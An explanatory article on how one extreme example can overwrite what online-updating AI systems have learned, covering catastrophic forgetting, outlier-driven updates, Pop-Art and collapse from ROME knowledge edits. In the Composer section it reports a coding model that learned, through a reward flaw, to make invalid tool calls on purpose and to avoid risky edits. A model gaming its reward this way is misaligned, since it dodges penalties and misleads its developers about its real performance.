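# How one extreme experience can overwrite learned dispositions in AI systems that update online

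## What online updating is, and what it can erase

Developers train most machine-learning systems on a large body of data, test them and then release them. After release, these systems' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights in a neural network) stay fixed. A system that updates online keeps changing its stored state as each example or small batch of examples arrives, without retraining on all the past data.

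Online updating lets a system follow a changing world. It also means that any example in the data stream can change the system, including a single example unlike any before it. That example changes the same store that holds what the system learned from thousands of ordinary examples.

### The basic update

Nearly all neural networks learn by some version of one rule:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here θ denotes the parameters. The gradient, g, describes how fast, and in which direction, the error on an example changes as each parameter increases. The learning rate, η, multiplies the gradient to set the size of the update. The gradient points towards more error, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The resulting change in the parameters is called the step.

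A food-delivery app might have a single parameter, its estimate in minutes of how long an order takes. After thousands of orders the estimate is 30, and the app tells customers to expect a wait of about half an hour, wherever and whenever they order. This behavior is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. In a language model, the dispositions people worry about are more like honesty or refusing harmful requests.

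Then a courier gets stuck in a snowstorm and one order takes 630 minutes. This order is an outlier, an example far from the system's usual data. Here the target, the answer the app should have given, is extreme; an outlier can also be extreme in its input, its reward or the error it causes. If the app measures error as half the squared difference between estimate and outcome, the gradient is the estimate minus the outcome, 30 − 630 = −600. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate jumps from 30 to 90 minutes, and the app now gives that estimate to every customer, however close they live to the restaurant.

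An example's influence is how much the final state would differ if that example had been absent or different. A copy of the app that never received the snowstorm order would still estimate 30 minutes, so right after the storm the order's influence is 60 minutes. Each normal half-hour order then reduces that influence by a tenth, and it falls below one minute after 39 such orders.

The toy model has only one parameter, so an error on one street has to show up on all of them. But a large network has billions of parameters, and a bad update on one example may or may not affect the rest of its behaviour.

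### Where the lasting change sits

When a system learns something, the change can be in any of three places. The first is the main weights, the parameters used for most of the model's computation for every user. The second is a fast-weight memory, a small set of weights that the model rewrites while reading its input. A strange passage can disturb this memory without changing the main weights. The third is outside the network, in stored text or trait scores, such as the notes that some chat assistants keep about a user and feed back to the model later.

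A person can repair a stored note by reading it and deleting it, but nobody can inspect the main weights and isolate the changes that the snowstorm caused.

The clearest public case of a product that changes its main weights in use is Cursor, a code editor built around AI models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company keeps training its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. Cursor serves a version of Composer to users, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages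 fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, is updated even faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours. They illustrate the method with a simpler reward than the one Cursor uses: 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and zero when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Under this simplified scheme, no single reaction can count for more than 0.75, so an extreme experience could not come from the reward, though it could still come from a very odd piece of code.

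Tab and Composer both use a very large number of examples for each update. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so roughly 30 million arrive in the time it takes to produce a new version. Each Composer cycle draws on billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress at all. One user's extreme experience is a very small part of that data, so even a product that updates several times a day has a fair amount of protection against a single freak example.

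Composer's online training is less protected against a steady push in one direction. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because these calls never earned a negative reward, Composer learned to make them on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Another flaw in the reward taught it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases, updates made after release shifted a general tendency, but the shift came from a long run of data rather than a single session.

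Cursor is also unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or with paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, has added a continual-learning feature for adapting to changing production environments. In robotics, continual learning is still at the research stage. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), from New York University's Center for Data Science, describes a world model (a network that predicts how its surroundings will behave) that responds, as it plans, to surprises such as an object weighing less than expected.

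### Ones and twos

In the 1980s, psychologists using neural networks to model human memory found that new training could erase what a network had already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported an example in 1989, in a small network they had taught to add.

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits had its own twelve input units, and the other four marked the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so digits that differ by one, such as 1 and 2, shared two of them. The network learned all the addition problems when McCloskey and Cohen drew them at random from the whole set. They then tried teaching in sequence, as a school might, starting with the sums involving 1 until the network made no errors and then moving to the sums involving 2.

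Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single run through the twos and to 30% after two runs, as Hetherington and Seidenberg recount in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). After fifteen runs, the network got none of them right. This abrupt loss of earlier learning, caused by new learning in the same parameters, is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

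Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and got much the same result. They trained it on 16 ones sums for 40 passes, then switched to 16 twos sums that didn't overlap with the first set, and averaged the results over five repetitions. After one pass through the twos, the number of ones sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6, and its average error on them rose nearly twentyfold. After five passes, it got 2.8 of them right.

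But they were not convinced that "catastrophic" was the right word. After 40 passes through the twos, the network got only 12.5% of the ones right. They then retrained it on a mixture of ones and threes. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. The threes took longer, although a fresh network learned the two sets equally easily. So the weights had kept much of the information about the ones even while the network was answering them incorrectly. This should make a damaged system easier to repair, but it does little for people using the system before the repair.

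Hetherington and Seidenberg also blamed the training schedule. Children do not learn all their ones, stop, and then see only twos, and the network needed only a little retraining to recover. This seems fair as an argument about psychology, but it helps less with a system that learns from a stream, where the ones may not reappear. They also noted that the learning rate, 0.25, was about seven times what one rule of thumb would give for a network of that size. McCloskey and Cohen had tried different learning rates, more hidden units and several other changes, and found no satisfactory cure.

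Networks also forget in tasks other than addition. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) had networks study items in sequence and then tested what they retained. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or went up and down. This matters for outliers because a network that cannot tell the familiar from the new has lost one obvious way to flag a strange example. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with memories learned in advance and one with information about context, but none solved the problems.

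People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then slowly forgot them as they learned new partners for the same nonsense syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, it lost the first list almost completely and tended to give the second list's answer when asked for the first.

### Why shared weights forget

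The usual explanation is that a neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, with each item spread across many weights and each weight used for many items. This lets the network give sensible answers to questions it wasn't trained on and cope with garbled inputs, but it also means that an update that improves one answer can spoil others. In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) credit the psychologist Robert French, who worked on the problem for much of the 1990s, with the theory that forgetting comes from overlap between the internal patterns a network uses for old and new material.

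A lookup table, by contrast, stores every entry in its own slot, so a new entry disturbs nothing, but the table can't answer a question that nobody has entered. The stability–plasticity problem is the difficulty of building a system that is sensitive to new input without being radically disrupted by it. The delivery app faces a crude version of this problem. If its learning rate is zero, a snowstorm can't affect its estimate, but it will never learn that the restaurant has moved across town. A rate of one makes the estimate equal to the last order's delivery time, in this case 630 minutes.

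Even a small step may not be safe. French suspected that the space of possible weights has cliffs, where a short move ruins earlier learning. He pointed to work by Kolen and Pollack, who trained a network with just nine adjustable numbers on a very simple logic problem and found that tiny changes in its starting weights made an immense difference to how long it took to learn. Their result is suggestive, but they measured learning time from a fresh start rather than forgetting in a trained network.

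New learning does not always damage old learning. Bell and Lawrence trained small networks to sort images of stripes into two categories by how closely spaced the stripes were, then trained them on a second sorting task. The second task either moved the boundary between the categories or kept the boundary and changed the angle of the stripes. Moving the boundary raised the error on the first task from 0.087 to 1.412, while changing the angle left it almost the same, at 0.079 compared with 0.076. When they held the first task fixed and varied the second at random, some second tasks caused heavy forgetting and others very little, so how much a network forgets depends a lot on what it learns next.

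They also found that the gradient at the start of the second task, before any training on it, strongly predicted how much the network would later forget. But the forgetting in the stripes experiments came after 1,000 passes through the new task, or roughly 8,000 steps with 1,000 images in batches of 128, so this result doesn't show how much a single update can erase.

### From a new lesson to a single example

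The older experiments have the same limitation. In the result "57% after a single run", a run was a pass through the whole set of twos, though the figure is easily misquoted as the effect of one update. The worst losses came after several passes. Ratcliff's networks were also learning a sequence of new items. These studies show that a run of new material can quickly wipe out old learning, but they don't show that one example is enough.

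Three kinds of updating are easy to confuse. The first is a single update on one example, as happened to the delivery app in the snowstorm. The second is repeated training on one example, as when an engineer trains a model on a single correction until the model retains it. The third is training on a long run of new data, as happened with the addition network and Composer. Evidence about one kind may have little bearing on the others.

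We still need to find out how large a change a single extreme example can cause, how much other behaviour changes with it, and how long the change lasts once ordinary data resume. In the delivery app, the change was 60 minutes, affected every street in town, and lasted for 39 orders. These effects are harder to determine in a network with billions of shared parameters.

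## Why one example can force a step of any size

The late courier moved the delivery app's estimate by 60 minutes because the error was 600 minutes and the learning rate was 0.1. The app moves its estimate by a tenth of any error, however large. An order that took 6,030 minutes would move the estimate by 600 minutes, and if a clerk typed 630,000 instead of 630, the estimate would move by about six weeks.

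One example can force a step of any size because squared error makes the step grow in direct proportion to the prediction error. A smaller learning rate shrinks every step by the same factor but sets no maximum, because a larger outlier can always offset the reduction.

If the app instead measured error as the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, the gradient would be +1 or −1 however late the food was. Every order would move the estimate by 0.1 minutes, so a single delivery delayed by a snowstorm would barely change it. But if the restaurant moved and deliveries began to take 45 minutes, the app would need 150 orders to catch up.

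### One bad reading in a running average

Suppose an assistant stores a score for how much it flatters its users, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the score after each conversation:

new score = old score + 0.01 × (observation − old score)

This running average uses the delivery app's rule with a learning rate of 0.01. The score has settled at 0.2 when a faulty script logs one conversation as a percentage instead of a fraction, and the system receives an observation of 100. The score jumps to 0.2 + 0.01 × (100 − 0.2) = 1.198, which is above the maximum of 1.

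Each ordinary observation of 0.2 then removes one percent of the remaining excess. After n observations, the excess is 0.998 × 0.99ⁿ, so about 458 observations bring the score back to within 0.01 of where it started.

A plain average, which gives every observation the same weight, can move much less after an extreme observation, but it recovers slowly. After 1,000 observations of 0.2, an observation of 100 moves it by only 99.8/1,001, or about 0.1. Because the average never discounts old data, the excess after N total observations is 99.8/N. It falls to 0.01 only when N reaches about 9,980, nearly 9,000 ordinary conversations after the bad one.

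| | Running average, rate 0.01 | Plain average after 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Jump after one observation of 100 | 0.998 | 0.0997 |
| Ordinary observations needed to get back within 0.01 | about 458 | about 8,980 |
| Jump after one observation of 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary observations needed to get back within 0.01 | about 1,146 | about 10 million |
| Observations needed to go halfway to a new, genuine level | 69 | 1,000 |

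The last row shows why designers of online systems often accept the bigger jump. If the assistant does become more flattering, the running average moves halfway to the new level in 69 conversations, while the plain average needs another 1,000. If the plain average already included 100,000 conversations, it would need another 100,000.

Lowering the running average's rate doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the disturbance smaller but longer. At a rate of 0.001, the bad reading moves the score by only 0.0998, but each later observation removes only 0.1% of the remaining excess. The excess summed over all later observations is 99.8, whatever the rate. A low rate helps if small errors are harmless and large ones are not, but it also makes the system slower to learn from accurate readings.

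### Why averaging over more examples is not enough

Another option is to wait for a batch of examples and average their gradients. If the snowstorm order arrives in a batch with 99 normal orders, the average error is 6 minutes instead of 600, and the estimate moves by 0.6 minutes.

Systems that update on one example at a time don't average over a batch, so an unusually large update can dominate, as Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*. They took three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which normally learn from batches of stored experience, and made them learn from each experience once, as it arrived. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, typical performance fell close to that of random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. The same algorithms learned successfully with stored batches.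 Outliers may not be the main reason for the difference, since a stored batch also mixes experiences from different times, while consecutive moments of a game are similar. But the result shows how much ordinary methods rely on averaging.

Averaging still doesn't limit how much one outlier can change the model. A batch of 100 divides the outlier's effect by 100, so an outlier with 100 times the error has the same effect as before. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved a stronger result for training spread over many computers, called workers. Each worker calculates a gradient from its own share of the data and sends it to a central server, which combines the gradients into one update. A "Byzantine" worker may send anything, whether because of a crash, bad data or malice.

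Their lemma covers every rule that multiplies each worker's contribution by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Under any such rule, a single Byzantine worker can make the total equal any update.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Call the contributions V₁ to Vₙ and the weights λ₁ to λₙ, and let U be the update that the last worker wants. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

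If a server adds up its workers' updates using fixed weights, a faulty worker that knows what the others will send can cancel their contributions and set the total to any value. Suppose four workers have equal weight and the first three send 1, 2 and 3. The fourth can make the average −10 by sending −46, since (1 + 2 + 3 − 46)/4 = −10. For a network with billions of parameters, it does the same sum for each one. If the server gives it a smaller weight, it only has to send a larger number. The server could set its weight to zero, but would first have to know which worker was faulty.

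Both averages in the flattery example are weighted sums of their observations, so the lemma applies to them too. A single observation, if extreme enough, can move either score to any value.

The lemma describes a worst case for a freak event in a neural network. A Byzantine worker can choose its whole vector, though it must know what the other workers sent to hit U exactly. A training example allows less control over the step. When a network predicts a single number under squared error, the example's input and the current parameters fix the line along which the parameters move. The target affects only how far they move along that line and in which direction. An absurd target can therefore make the step arbitrarily long, but it can't aim the step at a particular skill. An attacker who also controls the input has more control over the direction, while nobody controls a natural event such as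 a snowstorm.

To get around the lemma, the server needs a rule that isn't a weighted sum. The simplest is the median. With contributions of 1, 2, 3 and −46, the median is 1.5, and it would stay 1.5 if the last worker sent minus a billion. Extending this idea to long lists of parameters is harder. The server could pick the contribution with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat this. One sends something enormous, which drags the average far away, and the other sends that average, which the server then picks. Their own rule, Krum, scores each contribution only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, so remote contributions don't affect the scores of the rest. It tolerates f Byzantine workers if the total number of workers is greater than 2f + 2, so it needs at least five workers to guard against one.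 A system that updates on single examples has no other contributions to compare each one with.

### Error and sensitivity

In a network, the gradient of the squared error has two factors:

gradient = (prediction − target) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is a list of how much the prediction changes as each parameter changes. In the delivery app it was always 1. In a network it varies from input to input, so a moderately wrong prediction can also produce a huge step if the sensitivity is very large for that input.

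For small steps, the prediction moves by roughly the learning rate times the error times S, where S is the sum of the prediction's squared sensitivities to each parameter. If the learning rate times S equals 1, the prediction lands on the target. If that product is above 2, the prediction overshoots and ends further from the target than it started. Since S varies between examples, no single learning rate is safe for all of them.

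In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the learning rate by S. Each update is then meant to remove a chosen fraction of the current error, whatever the sensitivity. In each of three simulated robot tasks, the prediction's actual change was between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended one, excluding the most extreme 2% of updates.

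This removes one source of huge steps but not the other, which is the size of the error. A tenth of a huge error is still huge, so Sharifnassab and colleagues also reduce errors that are far above their usual size. Their rule for changing how the system chooses actions keeps the typical change steady, but they note that a rare event with an unusually good or bad outcome can still cause a correspondingly large change.

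With plain gradient descent, one example can force a step of any size, but some common optimizers limit the step. RMSProp, like the more widely used Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Elsayed and colleagues calculate that if RMSProp keeps 99.9% of its running measure at each step, a sudden large gradient after a long run of very small gradients can move a parameter by at most about 31.6 times the learning rate. A typical step is about equal to the learning rate, so one example can still move many parameters at once by some thirty times the normal amount.

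### A network that meets 65,535

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what rare, very large targets do to a network that learns from a stream. They trained a small network to take integers between 0 and 1,023 in binary and output their values. After every 1,000 samples, they showed it sixteen ones in a row, the binary form of 65,535, which is about 64 times the largest ordinary target.

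Learning rates from 0.00001 to 1 were tested, and the one with the lowest overall error was kept. For plain gradient descent, this was about 0.0003. Higher rates did worse overall because of the harm from large updates, but at this rate the network learned very little between the spikes, and its error curve was almost flat. RMSProp did about the same as plain gradient descent, so its limit on step size didn't help much here.

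The outliers in this experiment did most of their harm indirectly, because about five examples out of 5,000 forced a learning rate that was too low for all the others. The comparison shows each method at its best setting, so it measures how much learning suffers when the settings are chosen to avoid damage. It is less informative about how much a single outlier would erase at a normal learning rate. The outliers were also real data that recurred, and the network was supposed to learn them. Adapting to a freak event that never recurs would be even less useful.

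Van Hasselt and colleagues also worked out how the scale of the targets affects different parts of a network. In the last layer, the update is proportional to the error. In the lower layers, it is proportional to the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, because the error signal passes through those weights. Doubling all the targets doubles the errors and, once the network has learned the new scale, also doubles the last layer's weights. The lower layers then receive updates four times as large.

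If a neural-network version of the delivery app recorded times in seconds instead of minutes, its targets would be 60 times larger and its lower-layer updates 3,600 times larger, even though the deliveries and the task would be the same.

The lower-layer update grows with the square of the scale when the change of scale lasts. When a trained network receives its first outlier, the last layer's weights are still their ordinary size, so the lower-layer update grows only in proportion to the error. But the same step enlarges the last layer's weights, so a second outlier can cause a larger update to the lower layers than the first did.

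### How Pop-Art works

Van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy is called Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network learns to predict a normalized target, (Y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. The system then multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ to get a prediction in the original units.

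When an extreme target arrives, the system updates μ and σ before it trains the network. For example, suppose a delivery network's orders average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the statistics have an update rate of 0.1. The snowstorm order of 630 minutes is 60 standard deviations above the mean. The system moves μ from 30 to 90 and σ from 10 to about 180. The network then trains on the rescaled target, which is only about 3 standard deviations above the new mean.

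Changing μ and σ alone would alter every prediction the network makes. An order for which it had predicted 35 minutes had a normalized output of 0.5, and on the new scale 0.5 means 180 minutes. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer's weights w and offset b at the same moment:

w_new = (σ_old / σ_new) × w_old

b_new = (σ_old × b_old + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

The normalized output for that order becomes about −0.305, and 180 × (−0.305) + 90 is still about 35. The scale has changed, but the prediction for every possible input is the same.

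A target's normalized value always stays between −√((1 − β)/β) and +√((1 − β)/β), however extreme the target, where β is the update rate of the statistics. This range is −100 to 100 when β = 0.0001 and −3 to 3 when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the snowstorm order's normalized value is almost 3.

If the target lies a distance D from the old mean, the mean moves towards it by βD, leaving a gap of (1 − β)D. The new variance is (1 − β) times the old variance, plus β(1 − β)D², so it is at least β(1 − β)D². Dividing the squared gap by this minimum cancels D and leaves (1 − β)/β. The squared gap is therefore at most (1 − β)/β times the new variance, however large D is. This holds for any distribution of targets.

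In the experiment with integers, Pop-Art did much better than plain gradient descent, and its best learning rate, about 0.003, was ten times higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tried rescaling the targets without preserving the outputs. That version had the same best learning rate as Pop-Art and learned faster than plain gradient descent. But its error was high after each spike because the change of scale had distorted its outputs for small numbers. It needed a statistics rate as low as 0.0001, while Pop-Art could use about 0.3, which limits normalized targets to roughly 1.5.

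Even with Pop-Art, though, the original delivery app's single estimate would have jumped from 30 to 90 minutes at a learning rate of 0.1. The normalized step is small, but converting it back to minutes multiplies it by the new, much larger σ. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that Pop-Art is equivalent to leaving the targets unchanged and dividing the lower layers' updates by σ². The last layer still takes a step proportional to the raw error, so one extreme target can move the output by any amount.

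Pop-Art protects the lower layers, which hold the features that all the predictions share. In the snowstorm example, their update is less than a fifth of what a ten-minute error would normally cause, whereas without Pop-Art it would be 60 times that normal update. The drawback is that, until σ shrinks again, an ordinary ten-minute error changes the lower layers only about 1/325 as much as it did before.

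### Later work on large targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art so that game-playing systems could learn from real scores instead of clipped ones. Across 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards, the typical size of the gradient varied by a factor of more than a million. With Pop-Art, it varied by a factor of less than a hundred for 95% of the games.

The difference matters even more when one network learns all the games together, because the games with big scores dominate training. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained such a network on unclipped rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, its median score was 0.3%. With a version of Pop-Art that kept separate statistics for each game, the median was 107.0%.

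A more recent test suggests that the method helps mainly with large targets. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied all of a task's rewards by 1,000. On a scale where 1 is ideal play, a standard learning algorithm then scored 0.002, and the same algorithm with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When the rewards were very small, both versions scored close to zero.

Hessel's and Luo's experiments both involve targets that are large throughout training, so they provide little evidence about a single extreme example. The same is true of research on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new things. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that training on targets with a large average value is enough to reduce plasticity, even when the task never changes, and that larger targets do more harm. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement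 Learning* (2024), a survey, offers an explanation that begins with the proportional step, in which large errors produce large gradients. These gradients can make the parameters grow rapidly. These experiments weren't designed to test whether one very large step can do the same lasting harm as thousands of fairly large ones.

Other researchers have changed what the network predicts. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) object that running statistics like Pop-Art's keep changing the problem while the network is learning to solve it. They also say that squared error on large targets can make training diverge, while absolute error and the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones, make learning stagnate.

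One of their solutions is to train on a compressed target, which for positive numbers is the natural logarithm of one plus the target. The delivery app would then store 3.43 in place of 30 minutes, and the snowstorm order would count as 6.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, that order would move the stored value to 3.74, which converts back to 41 minutes instead of 90. An order of 63,000 minutes would raise the estimate to about 65 minutes, compared with 6,327 under plain squared error. One order can still move the estimate by any amount, but it has to be extremely large to move it far.

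Their other solution does limit the error signal at the network's output. They divide the range of possible targets into fixed bins and train the network to assign a probability to each. The gradient at each output is the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, which can never exceed 1. This limit is the same for a target in the highest bin as for a target in any other. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports large performance gains from replacing squared error with this kind of classification across a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks, and attributes them partly to better handling of noisy and changing targets.

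When language models train on text, they assign a probability to every possible next token, so no token, however surprising, can produce an unlimited error at the output. If one example forces an enormous step, the size must come from something else, such as the model's sensitivity to that input or an editing method that keeps updating the model until it gives the new answer.

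## Language models broken by a single edit

Knowledge editing uses a short calculation to update one fact, such as who owns a company, directly in a language model's weights. This takes less computation than retraining the model. Each edit is an online update on a single example. In 2024, researchers reported that a single edit could leave a model unable to produce coherent text.

### How ROME changes a fact

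The editing method was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the model's internal activity one location at a time to see what brought the answer back. Restoring activity in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had the strongest effects. Each of these blocks consists mainly of two weight matrices, applied one after the other.

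Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The first matrix helps turn "Space Needle" into a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which carries what the model knows about the Space Needle to later layers. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris". The weights stay fixed during this search. ROME then changes W once:

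W_new = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys usually vary together. The numerator combines the gap between the new value and the current one, v* − Wk, with a direction, C⁻¹k, that disturbs other stored keys as little as possible. The denominator, (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, is a single number. Multiplying both sides of the equation by k cancels it and gives W_new k = v*, so the edit closes the entire gap in one step, with no learning rate.

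A name produces a slightly different key in each sentence. To make an edit hold across contexts, Meng and colleagues put each of 50 short random texts before the name and average the resulting keys.

### Minecraft, created by IBM

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing editors. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to insert each statement into a fresh copy of the model. A single edit made GPT-2-XL collapse in 77 cases (about one in 285), GPT-J in 85 (about one in 258) and Llama2-7b in 21 (about one in 1,044).

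Yang and colleagues detected collapse with perplexity, the exponential of a model's average negative log-likelihood on a text. A perplexity of 68 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 68 equally likely tokens. They counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. In the worst GPT-2-XL case, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000. Giving every token in GPT-2-XL's vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 50,000, the size of the vocabulary.

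| Test | Chance | GPT-2-XL before | After the worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA: everyday physical reasoning, two options | 50% | 70.8% | 52.7% |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible ending, four options | 25% | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| LAMBADA: predicting the last word of a passage | 0% | 44.6% | 0% |

The worst edits to GPT-J and Llama2-7b also brought their scores on these tests down to about chance.

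The edits changed ordinary facts. One harmful edit changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. Another moved a place called Arthur from Illinois to California, and a third made Canada a member of FIFA instead of NATO. But changing Jon Larsen's music from jazz to opera did no damage. In the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the very start of the prompt.

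The usual tests could easily miss these collapses. One of them, locality, checks whether the model still gives its old answers to a few unrelated questions. When Yang and colleagues changed the maker of an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2-XL got a perfect locality score even though its perplexity was 6,275. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto scored zero on locality, but the model's perplexity was normal. Earlier studies also tended to report averages over sampled edits, and a few dozen collapses among 21,919 edits hardly change an average.

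### Two versions of one key

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in ROME's mathematics, found no error, and then checked the code. The key k appears four times in the formula, and all four should be the averaged key. The published code used the averaged key in only two places, both in the form C⁻¹k. In the other two it used the bare key, which is computed from the prompt without random text in front of it.

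For most facts the two keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm. When they differ, the denominator can come close to zero. Suppose a key has only two numbers and C can be ignored. If the averaged key is (3, 1), the correct denominator is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. If the bare key is (−0.3, 1), the mixed denominator is 3 × (−0.3) + 1 × 1 = 0.1, and the same numerator produces an update 100 times larger.

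In a follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the fraction's numerator and denominator. The last two rows below divide their average numerators by their average denominators, so they only roughly indicate the size of a typical update.

| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator, collapse cases | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |
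| Numerator, normal cases | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |
| Denominator, collapse cases | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Denominator, normal cases | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Implied update, collapse cases | about 4,200 | about 3,500 | about 460 |
| Implied update, normal cases | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

For GPT-2-XL, the implied update is about 500 times larger in the collapse cases, because the numerator is twice as large and the denominator is 240 times smaller. The huge step came from dividing a fairly ordinary error by a very small number, whereas in the delivery app it required a huge error.

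The faulty update still makes the requested edit. Multiplying it by the bare key cancels the small denominator, so the layer returns exactly v* for the original prompt. The denominator doesn't cancel for other keys, so their outputs can change enormously. The edit would therefore appear successful if only the edited fact were tested.

The two keys differ most when the subject is the first token. In GPT-style models, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. The first token has nothing before it, and its internal activity looks quite different from that of later tokens. In "Minecraft, created by", the bare key comes from a first token, while the averaged key always comes from later tokens because random text always precedes the subject.

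Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by putting random text before the harmful prompts, and the bare keys looked normal again. They also removed the special token that the tokenizers of Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b add at the start of every input. These models had survived the edits that broke the two GPT models, but without the token they collapsed too. The subjects in Llama2-7b's own 21 cases end in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and the researchers didn't work out why that matters.

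The pattern also holds for three new facts that Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited into GPT-2-XL in *KnowledgeDebugger*. Placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt, raised perplexity fiftyfold. Making Paris the capital of Germany did no harm, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt. An edit whose prompt began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token, also did no harm.

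### Repairing the formula

The repair is to use the averaged key throughout. Gupta and colleagues call their corrected version r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call theirs C-ROME. With C-ROME, the edits that had previously collapsed GPT-2-XL left it with a perplexity of at most 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model.

But C-ROME often failed to change the fact. On the hard cases, the edit succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2-XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama2-7b, whereas success on normal cases is typically above 90%. C-ROME stores the new fact under the averaged key, but a test prompt that starts with the subject produces the bare key, which is too different from the averaged key to retrieve the fact.

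Yang and colleagues then put random text in front of the test prompts as well. Success rose to 100% in both GPT models and 91% in Llama2-7b, but the new answer appeared for only 17% to 33% of reworded prompts. This is more of a workaround than a full repair, since someone who types "Minecraft was created by" without random text in front may still get the old answer.

The original facts may also remain in the weights after an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets a chosen 10% of the weights in GPT-2-XL's edited matrix to zero. With the mask applied, the model again preferred the original answer for 82% of the facts that hadn't been used to train it. The mask also lowered the perplexity of some collapsed models from more than a million to nearer the normal level. Bad output doesn't prove that the stored knowledge is gone,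 as was also the case with the 1980s addition network, which quickly relearned its ones.

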